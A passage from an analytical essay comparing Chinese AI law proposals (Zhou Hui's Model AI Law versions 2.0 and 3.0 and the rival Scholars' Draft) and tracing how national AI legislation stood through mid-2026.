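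Zhou's alternative, the negative list, still needs some idea of high risk. The same essay calls for special rules on "high-risk AI" (高风险人工智能), and a list of activities that need a licence is in effect a top grade. The European Union's AI Act, the usual example of a graded law, also defines much of its high-risk category by listing uses, including recruitment. The main difference is therefore who classifies a product. Under Zhou's system the regulator does it in advance and publishes the result, while under a law with general criteria the company has to apply them to its own products. Zhou's system is probably cheaper for companies if the list is short and rarely changes.

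### Three companies under version 2.0

Version 2.0 creates three tiers by limiting the filing duty to services with a certain number of users. Anyone who develops or provides AI on the negative list must first get a licence. Providers of unlisted services above the user threshold must file them, and the regulator supervises them afterwards. Companies that only do unlisted research and development, or whose unlisted services have fewer users, need neither a licence nor a filing.

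Suppose the list includes software for controlling power grids and the threshold is one million users. Both details and the three companies are invented.

The first company wants to build a grid control system. It needs a licence before development begins, even if it will have only three customers, because the user threshold doesn't apply to listed activities.

Another company runs a chatbot that helps four million schoolchildren with their homework. If the list doesn't mention tutoring, the company only has to file.

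A start-up that spends two years training a model to read old handwriting needs no permission and files nothing during that time. It still has nothing to file when it sells the service to 20,000 amateur genealogists, but if it reaches a million users, it will have to file like the tutoring company. Zhou's general requirements on fairness, explainability, ethics review and safety apply throughout, because they cover developers and providers of any size.

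The user threshold saves small companies paperwork, but it is a poor measure of harm. In version 1.0, the "user" of credit-scoring software is the bank, not the loan applicant. If version 2.0 counts users the same way, a company that sells to five banks has five users, although its software may score millions of people. The regulator could put credit scoring on the list, but the company would then move directly from the lightest tier to the heaviest.

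China's current filing rules use a different test, covering services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A small chatbot exempt under version 2.0 might therefore still have to file, unless the new law replaced these rules.

### Open source, safety spending, training data and special zones

Version 2.0 addresses Qiheng Chen's complaint about open source in two ways. Most students who post a free model online would fall below the user threshold, and anyone who offers free, open-source AI can have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. Zhou also wants compliance guidelines for open-source projects and wants government bodies to buy open-source products that meet national standards.

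A tax credit would reward developers and providers for spending on AI safety. This is unusual in the Chinese debate, where most proposed tax breaks are for research or investment. It would help because a company pays the whole cost of testing its model while much of the benefit goes to other people. But it would be hard to decide which spending qualifies. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a company might claim the credit for firewalls it would have bought anyway.

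On copyright, Zhou proposes both "statutory licensing" and "fair use" for training data. Under a statutory licence, a developer may use a novel without the author's permission but has to pay, while under fair use it needs neither permission nor payment. Zhou doesn't specify in the essay which material each rule would cover, so it is unclear when developers would have to pay authors. Cheng Ying, writing in the same collection, explains why developers want some exception. Her surveys found that Chinese models train mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and that copyright keeps high-quality sources such as CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, out of reach.

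Zhou would also reduce developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models. Hunter Dorwart's comments on version 1.0 were about companies having to satisfy overlapping rules, and Zhou's change would remove some of the overlap. But the people whose data went into the model would have weaker protection, and Zhou doesn't discuss what they would get in return.

His special AI zones (人工智能特区) would give their host cities more freedom to govern AI, within the limits of national law. Shenzhen used similar freedom in 2022, when its powers as a special economic zone allowed it to pass the country's first local law on intelligent connected vehicles, which gave driverless cars a clear legal basis for using its roads. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that local AI regulations mostly repeat national rules and promote local industry. Cities with more freedom could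 test different rules, but they might also compete for companies by offering the weakest ones.

Some other criticisms of version 1.0 still apply. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi's main complaint was that it gave no criteria for putting an activity on the list, and the essay gives none either. The essay sets out the AI regulator's duties more fully and adds an expert committee on ethics, but it takes no powers away from existing agencies. Zhou Hui may have dropped the faulty definition of a developer, which left out companies that also run their own services. In the essay he assigns the roles by activity, so a company that does both would have both sets of duties.

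### The rival Scholars' Draft

The other team, which includes Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, published its Scholars' Draft on 16 March 2024. The draft puts special duties on the developers and providers of "critical AI". Foundation models qualify based on their computing power, parameters and scale of use, and any AI used in critical infrastructure also qualifies.

The grid company would fall into this category, but it wouldn't need an AI licence to start work. It would have to register within seven working days of the regulator notifying it that its system was critical. It would also have to set up a security department, name a person responsible for AI protection, prepare an emergency plan and assess the system's risks at least once a year. The main argument for Zhou's licence is that without one, the regulator might learn about a dangerous system only after it was running. The argument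 against it is that officials may not know enough to judge a system before it is built.

The two drafts would treat the tutoring company and the start-up more alike than the terms "negative list" and "critical AI" suggest. The Scholars' Draft requires all developers and providers to assess security risks before they offer a product and to keep the report for at least three years. Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as centralised and precautionary and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and friendlier to innovation. That description is fair for the most sensitive systems, but version 2.0 spares small providers most dealings with the regulator.

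Even the dispute over grades is fairly narrow. The Scholars' Draft would require regulators to grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do, which is almost the same test that version 1.0 used for the negative list. Regulators would then have to announce which AI they had identified as critical. Companies could consult a published list under either proposal, but under the Scholars' Draft, those with systems near the boundary would face uncertainty until the list came out.

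The drafts differ more in how they treat people harmed by AI. Version 1.0 made any developer or provider that had failed in its duties prove that it wasn't at fault. The Scholars' Draft reverses the burden of proof only for providers of critical AI. But if an AI decision may significantly affect someone's interests, the draft lets that person demand an explanation, reject the decision if it was made solely by AI, and have a human take part in a new one. The rejected loan applicant could therefore demand an explanation, which version 1.0 did not allow.

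The Scholars' Draft also excludes free and open-source AI from the law altogether, whereas Zhou only reduces liability. Han Xuzhi, one of its drafters, argues that the publisher of an open model can't control what others do with it. This is true, but it is also a reason to check the most capable models before release. By early 2025, DeepSeek had become internationally famous with openly released models, so the exclusion could cover some of China's most important AI. Zhou's approach seems safer here because free release would not in itself remove the need for a licence.

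### Version 3.0

The group released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum held by the China Law Society's association for network and information law. Legal Daily singled out two additions: ethical governance throughout a system's life cycle, and regular assessment and adjustment of policy. The multilingual edition of 28 June lists Zhou first and the other twenty-nine authors alphabetically, which marks him as the leader.

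Some of the new material brings the Model AI Law closer to its rival. Zhou and colleagues add clauses on the rights of end users and a "safe harbour" for generative AI, which sets conditions under which a company is not liable for harm. They intend the safe harbour especially for cases where the cause of the harm is uncertain or several parties contributed to it. For example, if a chatbot produces a picture of someone else's cartoon character, the fault may lie with the user who wrote the prompt, the company running the service or the developer that chose the training data.

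The Scholars' Draft already had a safe harbour. Under its rules, the owner of the character sends the AI company a notice with initial evidence of the infringement. The company must pass it on to the user and promptly take steps such as blocking the prompt or closing the account. If it delays, it shares liability for the additional damage. It is also liable if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing.

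Chinese courts have meanwhile begun to settle such disputes without a special law. Legal 500 reports that a Hangzhou court, in a case about the character Ultraman, held that an AI platform can be liable if it profits from infringement and fails to take reasonable steps against it. A Changsha court refused to excuse a platform as a mere technical service when it stored infringing videos on its own servers. With a statutory safe harbour, companies would know in advance which steps are enough. The safe harbour would also be more lenient than these rulings if it let companies wait for a complaint before acting.

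Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers. This matters because the system relies heavily on companies' own safety assessments, and an employee may be the only person able to tell the regulator that one is false.

The policy review would require officials to check whether new and existing rules still suit the technology and its risks. For example, a rule written for chatbots might need changes once AI systems can make purchases for their users. The review could keep the law from becoming obsolete, but it conflicts somewhat with Zhou's wish for predictability, since companies that dislike unclear grades will also dislike frequent rule changes.

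Zhou's doubts about ethics review may help to explain the life-cycle provisions. According to Nanchang University Law School (2025), he told students at a lecture in Nanchang on 7 December 2024 that leading companies lacked practical guidance and that ethical principles were too abstract and case-specific to apply consistently. He also thought that the experts involved were not representative or neutral enough, and concluded that China should move towards governance by rules. If version 3.0 turns ethical principles into definite steps at each stage of a system's life, that change follows from his view. The expert committee added in version 2.0 fits his view less well.

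The Nanchang lecture is the latest known statement of Zhou's views in his own name, and version 3.0 appears to be the latest draft.

### Where national legislation stands

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans, but the legislature was in less of a hurry. A few days after the release of version 3.0, MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reported that Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the National People's Congress committee that reviews draft laws, saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach. His lack of urgency hurts the prospects of both scholars' drafts. His reluctance to draw on the EU's approach helps the case for Zhou Hui's negative list, though it doesn't show that the list had persuaded him.

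Regulators have since filled many of the gaps with narrower rules. Those on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, followed by rules on ethics review in March 2026 and on AI companions in July. The ethics rules require organisations to set up internal committees and send some high-risk projects to outside experts. This may supply some of the practical guidance Zhou found missing, but it relies more on the kind of experts he distrusted. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law also commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening safety supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for companies. Supervision remains divided among several agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, and there is no national AI office of the kind Zhou wants.

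Political support for some form of AI legislation has continued. In its October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party called for better AI laws and policies, according to *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026). The State Council called for faster work on a comprehensive law in its May 2026 plan. But the Standing Committee still set no date for a vote, and by mid-2026 the government had published no official draft.

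Zhi Zhenfeng, Zhou's colleague at the Institute of Law, defends the slower route. He told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should regulate particular fields first and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argued that AI in hospitals and AI in cars raise different problems, and that a law that tried to cover everything might end up as a set of empty principles. Lawmakers could meanwhile learn what works from court cases and local experiments. Even Zhang Linghan, who helped write a comprehensive draft, now emphasises the strengths of the gradual approach. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, writes that China's "rapid, targeted regulatory responses" distinguish it from other countries.

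Zhi's argument is strongest for problems confined to one industry and weaker for questions such as who pays when a faulty model causes harm through dozens of services, because separate rules could assign liability differently for the same fault. Zhi wants lawmakers to clarify the responsibilities of developers, providers and users within three to five years, and to move the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry regulations into higher-ranking law. He therefore accepts much of Zhou's case for legislation, but not that it must all be passed at once.

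The May 2026 plan calls for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and important uses of AI, alongside the comprehensive law. Lawmakers could therefore adopt something like Zhou's copyright exception for training data without first agreeing on a negative list or a national AI office.
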